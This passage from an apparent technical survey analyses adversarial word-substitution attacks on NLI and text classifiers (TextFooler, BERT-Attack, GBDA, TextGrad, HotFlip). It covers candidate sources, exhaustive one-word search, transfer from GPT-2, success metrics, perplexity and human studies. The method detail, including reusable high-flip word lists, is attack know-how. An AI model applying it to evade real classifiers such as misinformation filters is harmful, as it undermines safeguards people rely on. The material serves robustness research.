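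TextGrad probably isn't worth using with a budget of one. Twenty iterations with 20 draws take 400 forward and 400 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total equals about 1,200 forward passes. Testing 50 candidates at each of 20 positions takes only 1,000 forward passes and finds any substitution among them that flips the prediction. The gradient search saves computation once the budget is two or more, since the same candidates allow 475,000 two-word edits.

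### Where the candidates come from

Both kinds of search depend on the candidate set, and the three usual sources of candidates lead to different errors. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "The dogs are outdoors". The table shows one harmful replacement for "dogs" that each source could supply, with the correct label under SNLI's same-event convention.

| Source | Replacement | Why it may be on the list | Correct label |
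|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | frankfurters | synonym of another sense of "dog" | contradiction |
| Word embeddings | puppies | close in meaning but more specific | neutral |
| Masked language model | children | fits the sentence | contradiction |

WordNet groups synonyms by sense, so they are fairly safe substitutes if the program identifies which sense the sentence uses. A program that ignores senses will collect synonyms for all of them, and could replace "dog" with "frankfurter". Checking the part of speech doesn't prevent this, since both words are nouns.

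Embedding lists consist of a word's nearest neighbours. TextAttack's version of the genetic attack uses eight neighbours per word, whereas Hou and colleagues gave TextFooler 50. Few English words have 50 synonyms, so a list that long has to include words that are merely related. Some of these, such as "animals" in the example, are harmless in a particular pair.

A masked language model uses the whole sentence as context, so its candidates tend to be grammatical. BAE, a competing attack, hides the word and has the model fill the gap. Nothing in "The ___ are outdoors" favours "dogs" over "children", so the most fluent candidates may be the ones that change the label. TextGrad leaves the original word in place and takes the model's 50 most probable tokens at each position. This needs only one forward pass for the whole text, and Hou and colleagues cite earlier work that found such candidates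 closer in meaning to the original.

TextGrad then applies several hard rules. It replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, never removes or inserts a stop word, and rejects antonyms listed in WordNet. For NLI, it edits only the hypothesis. These rules would still allow "cats" to replace "dogs", because WordNet doesn't list the two as antonyms.

An attack can also drift from the original meaning if it replaces the same word more than once. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues looks up neighbours again after each substitution, so "dogs" could become "puppies" and then "kittens", even though each step looks small. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) prevents this by basing the permitted substitutes on the original sentence and forbidding repeated substitutions.

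### Pieces of words

GBDA and TextGrad edit tokens, which aren't always whole words. In an example from Guo and colleagues, GBDA chose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which together spell "juicy". But the tokeniser splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y", so the model receives different tokens from the ones the attack chose, and its prediction could be different too.

Guo and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens changed when converted to text and back, and that the affected texts still fooled the model. They calculated all their accuracy figures after this conversion. To avoid such changes, they suggest drawing sentences until the conversion leaves one unchanged.

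Fragments can also damage neighbouring words. When Guo and colleagues turned off the fluency penalty, GBDA changed "The European Commission" in a news story to "Thecom Commission". It replaced "European" with a fragment that was joined to "The", so changing one token altered two words. Morris and colleagues mention attacks that turn "aren't" into "aren'too". TextAttack avoids this by keeping the original text and making substitutions in it.

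TextGrad removes word fragments from its candidate lists, which also rules out any replacement that takes more than one token. BERT-Attack can build longer words by combining candidates for each piece, but the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching about 111,000 for a three-piece word with 48 candidates per piece. An attack that tests whole words with forward passes can use replacements with any number of tokens, because it substitutes the word in the text, tokenises the result and runs the model.

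### Trimming a longer edit

Attacks that can change several words often change only one. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) found that 17% of TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT with news stories, and 49% with film reviews, changed a single word. For CLARE, which uses a masked language model, the figures were 39% and 66%.

When a successful edit changes more than one word, the attacker can try to reduce it:

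1. Apply each change to the original text by itself and run the model. If one of them flips the prediction, keep that change and stop.
2. If none does, go back to the full edit and restore the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the prediction flipped.
3. Stop when restoring any of the remaining words would bring back the original prediction.

The first step is useful because restoring words one at a time can miss a one-word edit that flips the prediction. Suppose change A flips the prediction by itself, while changes B and C do so only together. If the attacker undoes A first, B and C keep the prediction flipped, but the attacker can't then undo either of them without losing the flip. Testing A by itself avoids this mistake and takes only one forward pass.

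If the procedure ends with two or more changes, a one-word change that flips the prediction may still exist. The search may never have tried the right word, or may have chosen a combination instead.

### Testing every candidate

For one-word edits, the attacker can settle the matter by trying everything:

1. Choose the positions and the candidates for each before running the attacked model.
2. Check that the model labels the original pair correctly.
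3. Put each candidate in each position in turn, tokenise the new text and run the model.
4. Record every flip, not only the first.

With 20 positions and 50 candidates for each, this takes 1,000 forward passes, which a graphics processor can run in batches. An eight-word hypothesis needs 400. Recording every flip matters in NLI because the first may be correct, as when replacing "dogs" with "cats" changes the true label, while a later one may be a valid attack.

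Testing every candidate can prove that no one-word edit in the set flips the prediction, but a failed gradient search can't. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, distinguish accuracy on the edits an attack finds from "oracle" accuracy, which requires the model to be right on every permitted edit.

Yang and colleagues ran exhaustive searches on 200 randomly sampled SNLI test pairs, editing only the hypotheses. For each word, they kept the five HowNet candidates closest to it by embedding similarity, so an average eight-word hypothesis had at most about 40 one-word variants. Changing one word could flip BERT's prediction on about 71% of pairs, and the search showed that no single candidate substitution could flip the other 29%. Allowing two, three and four changes raised the share of pairs that could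 be flipped to 88%, 92% and 94%.

Replacing one word was enough to change the prediction for only 20% of short film reviews. Hypotheses are shorter than reviews, so each word may matter more to the prediction. But replacing a single word is also more likely to change the correct label in NLI. Yang and colleagues assumed that their candidate words preserved meaning, so the new prediction may be correct for some of the 71%.

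The number of texts to test rises steeply with the number of edits. For r edits, with n positions and v candidates at each, it is at most of the order of (nv)ʳ. Yang and colleagues prove that this is polynomial for any fixed r, but it can still be impractical. For film reviews averaging 215 words, showing that BERT could withstand any three changes took an average of 1.8 hours per review. Using gradients to search the most sensitive positions first can help to find a flip sooner, but it doesn't shorten a proof that none exists.

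For larger budgets, Huang and colleagues calculate limits on the logits that cover all permitted edits at once. This takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The limits are loose, so the method can fail to certify a robust model. They used it on shallow networks and describe scaling it to large ones as an open challenge.

The candidate set also determines whether a robustness proof is useful. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves that, for certain texts and networks, replacing any one word with any other leaves the classification unchanged. That might be reassuring in sentiment analysis for a long review full of praise, but in NLI it would usually be a sign of overstability, since a model that still predicts entailment when "cats" replaces "dogs" is wrong.

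### Words that flip many sentences

Exhaustive search can also measure how vulnerable a model is to particular words. Xu and colleagues, whose paper the journal *Expert Systems* published in July 2025, define two measures for this. They start from the sentences that the model classifies correctly. A word's flip capability, κ, is the share of those sentences whose prediction changes when the word replaces some other word in the sentence. The model's robustness, ρ, is the share of all sentence–word pairs for which no position produces a flip. The two are related by

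ρ = 1 − (average of κ over the vocabulary).

For example, if a vocabulary had only three words, with κ values of 60%, 20% and 10%, their average would be 30% and ρ would be 70%.

Xu and colleagues calculated both measures exactly for BERT classifiers of news stories and film reviews by trying every word in every position. This took 197 hours for the news stories and 115 for the reviews on one graphics processor. ρ was 90.9% for the news stories and 83.8% for the reviews. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, a ρ of 90.9% still leaves roughly 2,700 words that can flip the classification of the average news story. The most powerful 0.1% of words could flip the classification of up to 38.7% of the news stories and 49.4% of the reviews.

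Xu and colleagues also developed a faster way to estimate ρ using gradients. They replace each word in turn with BERT's mask token and take the gradient there, whereas HotFlip takes it at the original word. They use this gradient to predict the probability of the correct label for every possible replacement, then test the replacements in order, starting with the lowest predicted probability. After a set number of consecutive failures, they switch to words that have already flipped many other sentences with the same label. Because the search tests every flip it counts but can miss others, it gives an upper bound on ρ. Their estimates for the two classifiers, 91.5% and 86.4%, are slightly above the exact values.

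SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ and tries each one at every position in a new sentence. From up to 50 successful edits, it picks the one with the best combined score for fluency and similarity to the original. It succeeded on 82.7% of news stories and 93.5% of film reviews, counting only edits above a similarity threshold. Human annotators judged that the original label still applied to 87% of a sample of the news edits and 93% of a sample of the review edits. The attacker needs gradients only to estimate κ, so someone with access to the model could leak the list of words to others, who could use it without access to the parameters.

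None of the four datasets in these experiments is an NLI dataset, and ρ would need adapting for NLI because it counts every flip against the model, even when the new word changes the correct answer. Replacing the subject of an entailed hypothesis with "nobody" should usually change the label, so a high κ for "nobody" may reflect correct predictions, and a ρ of 100% would mean that the model ignores such words. A more suitable version would count only candidates that preserve the correct label for the given pair and position. Exhaustive testing would then take little compute, but someone would first have to decide which candidates qualify.

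## Measuring how often the attacks succeed

Few researchers test every candidate replacement. Most report how often a search finds replacements that change the model's prediction. This rate depends on which premise-hypothesis pairs they count, how many words the attack may change, and how many times it may run the model.

### Four measures

*Attack success rate* is the share of attacked pairs on which the model's prediction changes. Researchers normally attack only pairs that the model labels correctly, so the rate is also the share of correct predictions that the attack makes wrong. *Accuracy under attack* is the share of all test pairs that the model still labels correctly after the attack. Pairs that the model got wrong from the start lower this accuracy but don't affect the success rate.

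Suppose an attacker tries ten pairs on each of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Accuracy under attack | 2 of 10 = 20% | 2 of 10 = 20% |
| Attack success rate | 6 of 8 = 75% | 3 of 5 = 60% |

Both models end up with 20% accuracy, but the attack worked less well on model B, which had fewer right answers to lose. Anyone who knows the original accuracy can convert one measure into the other:

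attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ original accuracy).

The choice of measure can affect which model looks more robust. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler and used it to edit hypotheses from MNLI's matched set. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 6.7% for InferSent (2017), from 77.6% to 7.7% for ESIM (2016) and from 85.1% to 9.6% for BERT (2018). The attack worked about equally well on all three, with success rates of 90.6%, 90.1% and 88.7%. Comparing only the accuracy left after the attack makes BERT look clearly more robust than InferSent, because its accuracy was over 40% higher in relative terms.

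*Query count* is the average number of times an attack runs the target model. TextFooler and BERT-Attack first query the model to find the words that matter most. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, BERT-Attack swaps each one for a mask token, and both record how far the score of the correct label falls. An 11-word hypothesis therefore takes 11 queries before either attack tries a substitute word. Query count excludes backward passes and computation by other models, so it can understate how much computation a gradient attack uses.

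*Edit rate* is the share of words that the attack changes. One changed word is 12.5% of an eight-word hypothesis but under 6% of an 18-word premise, so edit rates for hypotheses and premises aren't directly comparable. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports an edit rate of 8.8% for MNLI hypotheses, which averaged 11 words, compared with 15.2% for TextFooler. That is roughly one word per hypothesis for BERT-Attack and 1.7 for TextFooler. A successful attack must change at least one word, so most of BERT-Attack's successes on hypotheses probably changed exactly one.

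None of these measures checks whether the correct label has changed too, so some of the successes below may be correct changes.

### GBDA on three models

Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs per dataset, sampling up to 100 sentences for each input. The table gives their results for MNLI's matched set. Similarity is the cosine between two vectors, one for the whole original text and one for the whole edited text, both produced by a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder.

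| Model | Original accuracy | After editing hypotheses | After editing premises | Similarity (hypotheses, premises) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 84.6% | 7.1% | 10.2% | 0.87, 0.92 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 81.7% | 2.8% | 11.0% | 0.82, 0.88 |
| XLM (2019) | 76.9% | 1.3% | 8.4% | 0.74, 0.80 |

For BERT, the success rates are about 92% on hypotheses and 88% on premises. BERT kept more accuracy than XLM when GBDA edited hypotheses, but the edits used against BERT stayed closer to the original text, so the difference isn't good evidence that BERT is more robust.

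In the GBDA paper, Guo and colleagues report each result as a pair of figures without explaining which sentence each figure refers to. The first figure is almost certainly for attacks on the hypothesis and the second for attacks on the premise. Li and colleagues, who attacked the two sentences separately in the BERT-Attack paper, labelled their results in that order, and the GBDA paper reprints them in the same order alongside its own.

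The gap between 7.1% and 10.2% is probably real, because with 1,000 pairs in each test, 3.1 percentage points is about two and a half standard errors. BERT's accuracy on the mismatched set fell to 7.4% and 8.8%, a gap small enough to be chance. But the gaps for GPT-2 and XLM on the matched set were seven to eight points, and TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 9.6% when it edited hypotheses and 25.3% when it edited premises.

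Premises are harder to attack, probably for at least two reasons. First, they are about twice as long as hypotheses and often contain details that the hypothesis doesn't mention, so many of their words have little effect on the label. Second, models can often guess the label from clues in the hypothesis alone, as Kaushik and colleagues found, and editing the premise leaves those clues in place.

Gradients don't seem to explain why GBDA works better on premises than TextFooler. BERT-Attack doesn't use gradients, and its gap is only four points. It also changed 7.9% of the words in the premises, whereas TextFooler changed 26.5%, or five to six words in a 21-word premise. BERT-Attack's replacements come from a masked language model, while TextFooler's come from a list of near-synonyms, which may contain few words that affect the prediction.

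### Attacking BERT through GPT-2

To test the transfer version of GBDA, Guo and colleagues ran the search on GPT-2 and drew up to 1,000 sentences for each pair, stopping when BERT misclassified one. The three comparison attacks used BERT's scores as well as its predicted labels.

| Attack on BERT, matched MNLI | Hypotheses: accuracy | Hypotheses: queries | Hypotheses: similarity | Premises: accuracy | Premises: queries | Premises: similarity |
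|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, from GPT-2 | 2.3% | 37 | 0.75 | 10.8% | 133 | 0.79 |
| BERT-Attack | 7.9% | 19 | 0.55 | 11.9% | 44 | 0.68 |
| TextFooler | 9.6% | 78 | 0.57 | 25.3% | 152 | 0.65 |
| BAE | 25.4% | 68 | 0.88 | 36.2% | 120 | 0.88 |

GBDA lowered accuracy the most, though when attacking premises it beat BERT-Attack by only about one point and used three times as many queries. BAE was the least successful but stayed closest to the original text. Part of the difference in success may come from how much change each attack allows, as with the synonym attacks that Morris and colleagues compared.

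The attacks may also not have been tested on the same model. Guo and colleagues say they ran all of them on a copy of BERT from the TextAttack library, with 84.6% accuracy. But their figures for BERT-Attack and TextFooler are identical to those Li and colleagues had already published for a copy with 85.1% accuracy. These are probably the older results, in which case only BAE and GBDA were tested on the same copy. The half-point difference in original accuracy can't explain the larger differences in the table, but it could matter for the one-point difference on premises.

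GBDA's average query counts may come mostly from failed attacks, each of which uses all 1,000 draws. If the averages include these attacks, failures on 2.3% of pairs contribute 23 of the 37 queries for hypotheses, and the remaining pairs need only about 14 each. For premises, failures would contribute 108 of the 133 queries. These counts exclude the search on GPT-2, which runs 1,000 blends through that model for every pair.

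The transfer attack reduced BERT's accuracy on hypotheses to 2.3%, compared with 7.1% for the white-box attack. But the transfer attack could sample ten times as many sentences, and its edits were less similar to the originals, so this doesn't mean that GPT-2's gradients are better than BERT's own at finding BERT's mistakes.

Much of the strength of GBDA's transfer attack probably comes from the number of draws, since it can keep drawing until an example works. Jin and colleagues tested a more ordinary kind of transfer on SNLI, where the attacker had only one fixed adversarial example for each pair. BERT still correctly classified 59.3% of the examples that had fooled ESIM and 67.7% of those that had fooled InferSent.

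Attacks using the same GPT-2 distributions also worked against two later models. On matched MNLI, RoBERTa's (2019) accuracy fell from 88.1% to 4.1% with edited hypotheses and 15.1% with edited premises, and XLNet's (2019) fell from 87.2% to 3.9% and 13.7%, respectively. These attacks needed more queries than those on BERT, and similarity was lower, at about 0.7 for hypotheses. Still, all three models evidently share many weaknesses with GPT-2, even though XLNet and RoBERTa are more accurate than BERT on ordinary pairs.

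### What gradients add

Hou and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of gradient and query-based attacks on NLI, testing TextGrad against seven others. They used matched MNLI and RTE, a much smaller dataset whose labels show only whether the premise entails the hypothesis. All the attacks edited only the hypotheses. The table gives success rates on BERT and the large versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT (2019).

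| Attack | MNLI: BERT | MNLI: RoBERTa | MNLI: ALBERT | RTE: BERT | RTE: RoBERTa | RTE: ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Query-based* | | | | | | |
| TextFooler | 74.8% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 59.6% | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| BBA | 82.9% | 78.4% | 77.8% | 60.7% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| BAE-R | 87.0% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 65.7% | 71.2% | 81.9% |
| Greedy | 88.2% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 60.7% | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 88.8% | 86.8% | 85.2% | 64.6% | 74.6% | 79.2% |
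| *Gradient-based* | | | | | | |
| HotFlip | 54.4% | 26.4% | 29.1% | 45.5% | 70.3% | 35.0% |
| GBDA | 93.4% | – | – | 68.2% | – | – |
| TextGrad | 94.1% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 71.9% | 83.9% | 87.4% |

BBA uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which edits to test. BAE-R is the version of BAE that only replaces words. GBDA has no results for RoBERTa or ALBERT because its released code includes a matching language model only for BERT.

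On MNLI, GBDA and TextGrad beat the best query-based attack against BERT by a modest margin of about five percentage points, and GBDA had the advantage of no limit on how many words it could change. The RTE samples are small. Most of the published percentages for BERT are consistent with a total of 178 attacked pairs, in which case TextGrad beat GBDA by six or seven pairs and BAE-R by 11.

Comparing TextGrad with the attack labelled "Greedy" gives the closest estimate of what the gradients contribute. The greedy attack generates candidates the same way as TextGrad, but it finds the important words by querying the model, then tests replacements one position at a time. TextGrad's success rate was 5 to 6 points higher on MNLI and 5 to 11 points higher on RTE. The greedy search can't restart if it reaches a dead end, so some of TextGrad's advantage may come from restarts rather than gradients.

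Access to gradients doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Hou and colleagues also gave HotFlip 50 candidates per position from TextGrad's method, but it flipped far fewer predictions than greedy search on every model and dataset. On MNLI, its success rate was 34 points lower for BERT and about 60 points lower for RoBERTa and ALBERT. HotFlip relies on a single gradient at the original word, whereas TextGrad recomputes gradients as it goes and greedy search measures each replacement's effect directly.

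TextGrad's extra success also takes more time. On film reviews from SST-2, the two-label version of SST, TextGrad averaged 3.65 seconds per attack, compared with 1.15 for BAE-R, 1.69 for BERT-Attack and 11.44 for GBDA. Hou and colleagues allowed the query-based attacks up to 2,000 queries, but these attacks usually stop much earlier. An evaluator who chooses a query-based attack could use the time saved to search more widely.

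These aren't one-word success rates, since the 25% limit on changed words allows two changes in an 11-word hypothesis and five in a 20-word one. Hou and colleagues varied the limit only on SST-2, with BERT as the target:

| Share of words that may change | TextGrad | BAE-R | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.6% | 20.1% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 53.6% | 27.5% |
| 15% | 77.7% | 70.5% | 39.8% |
| 25% | 93.5% | 86.6% | 56.1% |

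When TextGrad could change only 5% of the words, or one word in a 20-word sentence, its success rate was a third of its rate at 25%. The drop could be smaller for NLI, where a single word makes up more of the hypothesis. The exhaustive search by Yang and colleagues is a better guide to one-word edits than any figure in the two tables above. It flipped BERT's prediction on about 71% of their SNLI pairs.

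The results also vary between papers. The accuracies reported by Guo and colleagues imply a success rate of 91.6% for GBDA on BERT with edited hypotheses, close to the 93.4% that Hou and colleagues found. For TextFooler, the accuracies in its original paper imply 88.7%, but Hou and colleagues found 74.8%. The 25% limit probably explains part of this difference, since the original attack could keep replacing words until the prediction changed.

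### Comparing an attack with random edits

A high success rate doesn't by itself show that an attack is good at finding weaknesses. A fragile model might fail after almost any edit, in which case random replacements would do nearly as well.

Jin and colleagues had TextFooler randomly choose which words to replace instead of ranking them by importance. They kept the edit rate at 18.5% of the words in SNLI hypotheses and chose the replacement words as before. The ordinary attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%, while the random version reduced it only to 59.2%. These drops correspond to success rates of about 96% and 34%.

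Position therefore matters a great deal when the number of edits is fixed. Yoo and colleagues found that the order in which words were tried made much less difference, probably because their searches could move on to other words after a poor start. Even with random positions, TextFooler flipped about a third of BERT's correct predictions, but those edits weren't fully random because it still picked the replacement that most lowered the model's confidence. A stricter control would also choose the new word at random from the permitted candidates.

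In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used random replacement words in an experiment on language models. They measured how well four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and two small Qwen2.5 models (2024) predicted each next token in 300 Wikipedia passages. At a fixed share of randomly chosen positions, their version of HotFlip tested the 50 top-ranked tokens and kept the one that raised the loss most, or the original token if none raised it.

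For every token that HotFlip replaced, the control put a random vocabulary item in the same position. HotFlip raised the loss more than random replacement did on all six models. With 5% of positions selected, HotFlip raised the smallest GPT-2's average loss from 3.92 to 5.38, while random tokens raised it to 4.81. With 30% selected, the loss reached 11.03 with HotFlip and 8.52 with random tokens. At both rates, HotFlip increased the loss by about one and a half times as much as random replacement, so over half of the increase would have occurred without any search.

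Much of HotFlip's advantage also came from testing the shortlist. When Chan and colleagues tried only the top-ranked token at 30% of positions, the loss was 8.91, slightly higher than with random tokens. With a shortlist of 100, it reached 11.65. To separate the gradient's contribution from that of testing, they would need a control that tests 50 random tokens at each position and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

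The random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, so many of them would have made no sense in context. An NLI attack limited to plausible replacements has a smaller and less disruptive set of words, and its random control should draw from that same set. The experiment also measured loss in predicting text, so it doesn't give a rate of flipped labels for GPT-2 or Qwen2.5.

### Results on newer models

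*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) tested two general-purpose models released in 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. It used XNLI, which extends MNLI's task to 15 languages. On unedited English pairs, Gemini had 73% accuracy and Llama had 52%, both well below what a fine-tuned BERT achieves on MNLI.

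Their word substitution attack used BERT to find replacement words that fit the context. For Gemini, each token had a 15% chance of being replaced. The program made these substitutions without using any information from the model under test, so the experiment resembles a random control more than the searches above. It can show that a model is sensitive to changed words, but not how often a determined attacker would succeed.

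Before the attack, Gemini's accuracy in six languages ranged from 56% in Thai to 73% in English and Spanish. Afterwards, its accuracy in all six was within a four-point range, and it answered "neutral" for most pairs in nearly every language. Ioannou and colleagues interpret this as Gemini choosing a safe answer when uncertain. Many of the edited pairs may also have really been neutral, since replacing a word with one that merely fits the sentence can easily break an entailment. Llama lost a smaller share of its accuracy in English than in the other languages, but it had been right only about half the time before the attack.

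Flips are harder to count for models that generate text, because such a model can give different answers when run twice on the same pair. Ioannou and colleagues ran Gemini 25 times on each of 200 pairs per language, and on the edited Thai pairs, its most common answer to a pair came up in only 67% of runs on average. If an evaluator runs such a model once before an edit and once after, some of the apparent flips will be ordinary variation. Comparing the most common answers over repeated runs reduces this problem.

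Llama's parameters are public, so a researcher could run GBDA or TextGrad on it directly. An attacker outside Google would have to attack Gemini by querying it or by transferring adversarial examples made on another model.

Other recent work has improved the search but kept older targets. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, attacked classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and an older recurrent network. Their attack uses beam search to look for small edits, and it can replace words, delete them or leave them unchanged. It succeeded on 97% of texts across five misinformation tasks. Their counts imply that about 2,350 of the 6,503 successful edits, or 36%, replaced a single word. Human judges found that only 7% of a sample of the attack's outputs kept their original meaning.

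## Checking that the changed sentence reads naturally

An attack's success rate can include edited sentences that nobody could make sense of. If the edited hypothesis is gibberish, careful readers can't settle on a correct label, so the model's answer can't be clearly wrong. Even when the label is clear, an error on a sentence that nobody would write is weaker evidence of a fault than an error on an ordinary one. Researchers check naturalness by computing perplexity with a language model or by asking people, and the two methods often give different results.

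### Perplexity and sentence length

For a text x with n tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(NLL(x) / n),

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood, as in GBDA's objective. A perplexity of 200 means that the tokens have a (geometric) average probability of 1 in 200.

If a replacement word adds 6 units to the negative log-likelihood, making the text about 400 times less probable, it multiplies the perplexity by exp(6/n), where n is the number of tokens. The factor is exp(0.6), or about 1.8, in a 10-token hypothesis, but only exp(0.03), or about 1.03, in a 200-token film review. An attacker would need 20 such words in the review to raise its perplexity as much as one does in the hypothesis. Increases in perplexity therefore aren't comparable between NLI and longer texts. Scoring the premise along with the hypothesis also makes the increase smaller, and a 20-token premise lowers the factor from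 1.8 to 1.2.

Perplexity can fall when a sentence becomes less probable. A 10-token hypothesis with a negative log-likelihood of 50 has a perplexity of about 148. If a one-token word is replaced by a word that splits into three tokens, and this adds 6 to the negative log-likelihood, the new hypothesis has 12 tokens and a perplexity of about 106.

Short texts also have high and erratic perplexities even when unedited. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the values became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. Two sentences about Nero scored 77 and 188 separately but 61 together. Removing the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280.

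### What GBDA's fluency term does

GBDA penalises improbable text during the search. To show the effect, Guo and colleagues attacked two news stories with and without the penalty, keeping the other settings fixed. One story reports that the number of personal computers will double by 2010. With the penalty, GBDA changed "personal computers" to "personal consumers", and GPT-2 classified the story as business instead of science. Without the penalty, GPT-2 still misclassified the story, but the altered text contained passages such as "worldwide pensions expected to doublearound about 1.3 billion audits investors".

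The penalty clearly helps to keep words whole and sentences grammatical, but it does less to keep the sentences sensible. In the other story, the European Union's accession talks with Turkey became accession talks with Barcelona, which is grammatical but doesn't make sense because a city can't join the EU by itself.

Two examples can't show how often the penalty works. In the abstract of the conference version, Guo and colleagues also report that GBDA's edits were about as hard to notice as those of earlier attacks, based on automated and human evaluation.

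### Perplexities on MNLI

Hou and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, to score the output of each attack on matched MNLI. The columns show which model was attacked.

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 290 | – | – |
| BAE-R | 196 | 191 | 224 |
| TextGrad | 193 | 212 | 264 |

TextGrad and BAE-R have nearly the same perplexity on BERT, and BAE-R has the lower perplexity on the other two models. The gap between GBDA and TextGrad is smaller than it looks, at about 0.4 units per token, or 4 units over a 10-token hypothesis. The single improbable word in the example above adds more than that.

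Comparing TextGrad with GBDA by GPT-2 XL perplexity favors TextGrad, because TextGrad chooses its final text by GPT-2 perplexity, which is nearly the same measure.

The table has no row for the unedited text, so it doesn't show how much any attack raised perplexity. All its values fall within the range that Wang and colleagues found for short, well-written passages. These values can't establish whether the edited hypotheses are natural.

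### Where readers and perplexity disagree

Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity and human preference for their Metropolis–Hastings attack on SNLI. Volunteers ranked the versions of a sentence produced by the three attacks from 1 (most fluent) to 3.

| Attack | Perplexity | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 834.1 | 1.93 |
| Metropolis–Hastings without gradients | 358.8 | 1.80 |
| Metropolis–Hastings with gradients | 332.4 | 2.03 |

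The version with gradients had the lowest perplexity but the worst average rank. Zhang and colleagues suggest that shortlisting words by gradient may have made the sentences less fluent to human readers.

That explanation may not be needed, because the volunteers ranked only 20 examples and even the largest gap, 0.23, could easily be chance. If three people did the ranking, as in the study's check of film reviews, the gap of 0.10 between the gradient version and the genetic attack amounts to moving six of 60 rankings by one place. The more striking result is that the genetic attack's perplexity was two and a half times as high, yet the volunteers showed no clear preference against it.

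Part of the reason is probably that only the Metropolis–Hastings search includes a sentence's probability in its objective. The genetic attack makes grammatical mistakes, such as changing "empty trash cans" to "empties trash cans". A reader may consider this mistake minor, but a language model can assign "empties" a very low probability.

Readers can also understand an edited sentence differently from the original even when its perplexity is low. Hou and colleagues took 100 film reviews from SST-2 that both TextGrad and BAE-R had attacked successfully, shuffled the 200 edited versions, and asked four annotators whether each was positive or negative. On average, the annotators chose the original label for 43.5% of TextGrad's versions and 39.75% of BAE-R's.

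Hou and colleagues interpret this as slightly better quality for TextGrad, but a gap of under four points on 100 reviews is weak evidence. More importantly, both figures are low. The annotators had only two labels to choose from and picked the opposite one more often than the original, so in most cases the classifier's new answer agreed with theirs. Hou and colleagues had picked BAE-R for this test because it did best on automatic measures of quality. The annotators didn't rate fluency, so the result doesn't show whether the reviews read naturally.

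### How people perceive edited text

The largest of these human studies is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They recruited 378 adults and tested nine word-based attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews. The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Participants saw five edited and five unedited texts, one at a time, and never two versions of the same text. They chose positive or negative, judged the grammar, rated the clarity of the meaning from 1 to 4, and decided whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the altered words.
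2. They saw four more edited texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and tried to pick them out.
3. They compared those four texts with the originals, looking for new grammar errors and changes of meaning.

The table gives results from the first part for five of the attacks. FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack, and PSO searches among replacements from HowNet.

| Text | Judged computer-altered | Clarity (1–4) | Given the original label |
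|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.4% | 3.44 | 88.8% |
| FGA | 46.5% | 3.06 | 84.2% |
| BAE | 50.6% | 2.64 | 55.4% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 2.72 | 85.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 2.40 | 71.1% |
| PSO | 68.5% | 2.34 | 63.5% |
| All nine attacks | 60.3% | 2.60 | 71.9% |

Participants suspected a fifth of the unedited texts, so a suspicion rate of 20% is a more realistic target for an attack than zero, but none of the nine attacks came close to it. In texts they suspected, participants found 45% of the altered words without knowing how many there were. In the second part, where they knew the number, they found 52%.

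How natural an edit looked was largely unrelated to whether it preserved the correct label. Participants found BAE's edits less suspicious than TextFooler's, but they gave BAE's edits the original label only 55% of the time, little better than guessing. They usually gave TextFooler's edits the original label. An attacker who selects only for fluency may therefore end up with more edits that change the correct label.

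Participants were more suspicious of less clear texts. They judged 87% of the edited texts with the lowest clarity rating to be computer-altered, compared with 26% of those with the highest. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that texts with grammar errors aroused *less* suspicion than texts without them, but they may have coded the answers backwards. The question was whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means that it has no errors. Such a mistake would explain this surprising result. It would also explain why BERT-Attack appears to have the fewest errors when participants saw the edited text alone but the most when they compared it with the original, while CLARE shows the opposite pattern.

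These figures don't transfer directly to one-word edits of hypotheses. The study included neither NLI nor gradient-based attacks, and its texts had up to 50 words. Only about 13% of the judgements in the first part were of texts with at most 10% of their words changed, while about 27% were of texts with 35% to 40% changed. Suspicion rose with the share of altered words, so careful one-word edits should do better than the averages. FGA's good result may also be partly due to its 20% limit.

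### A check for edited hypotheses

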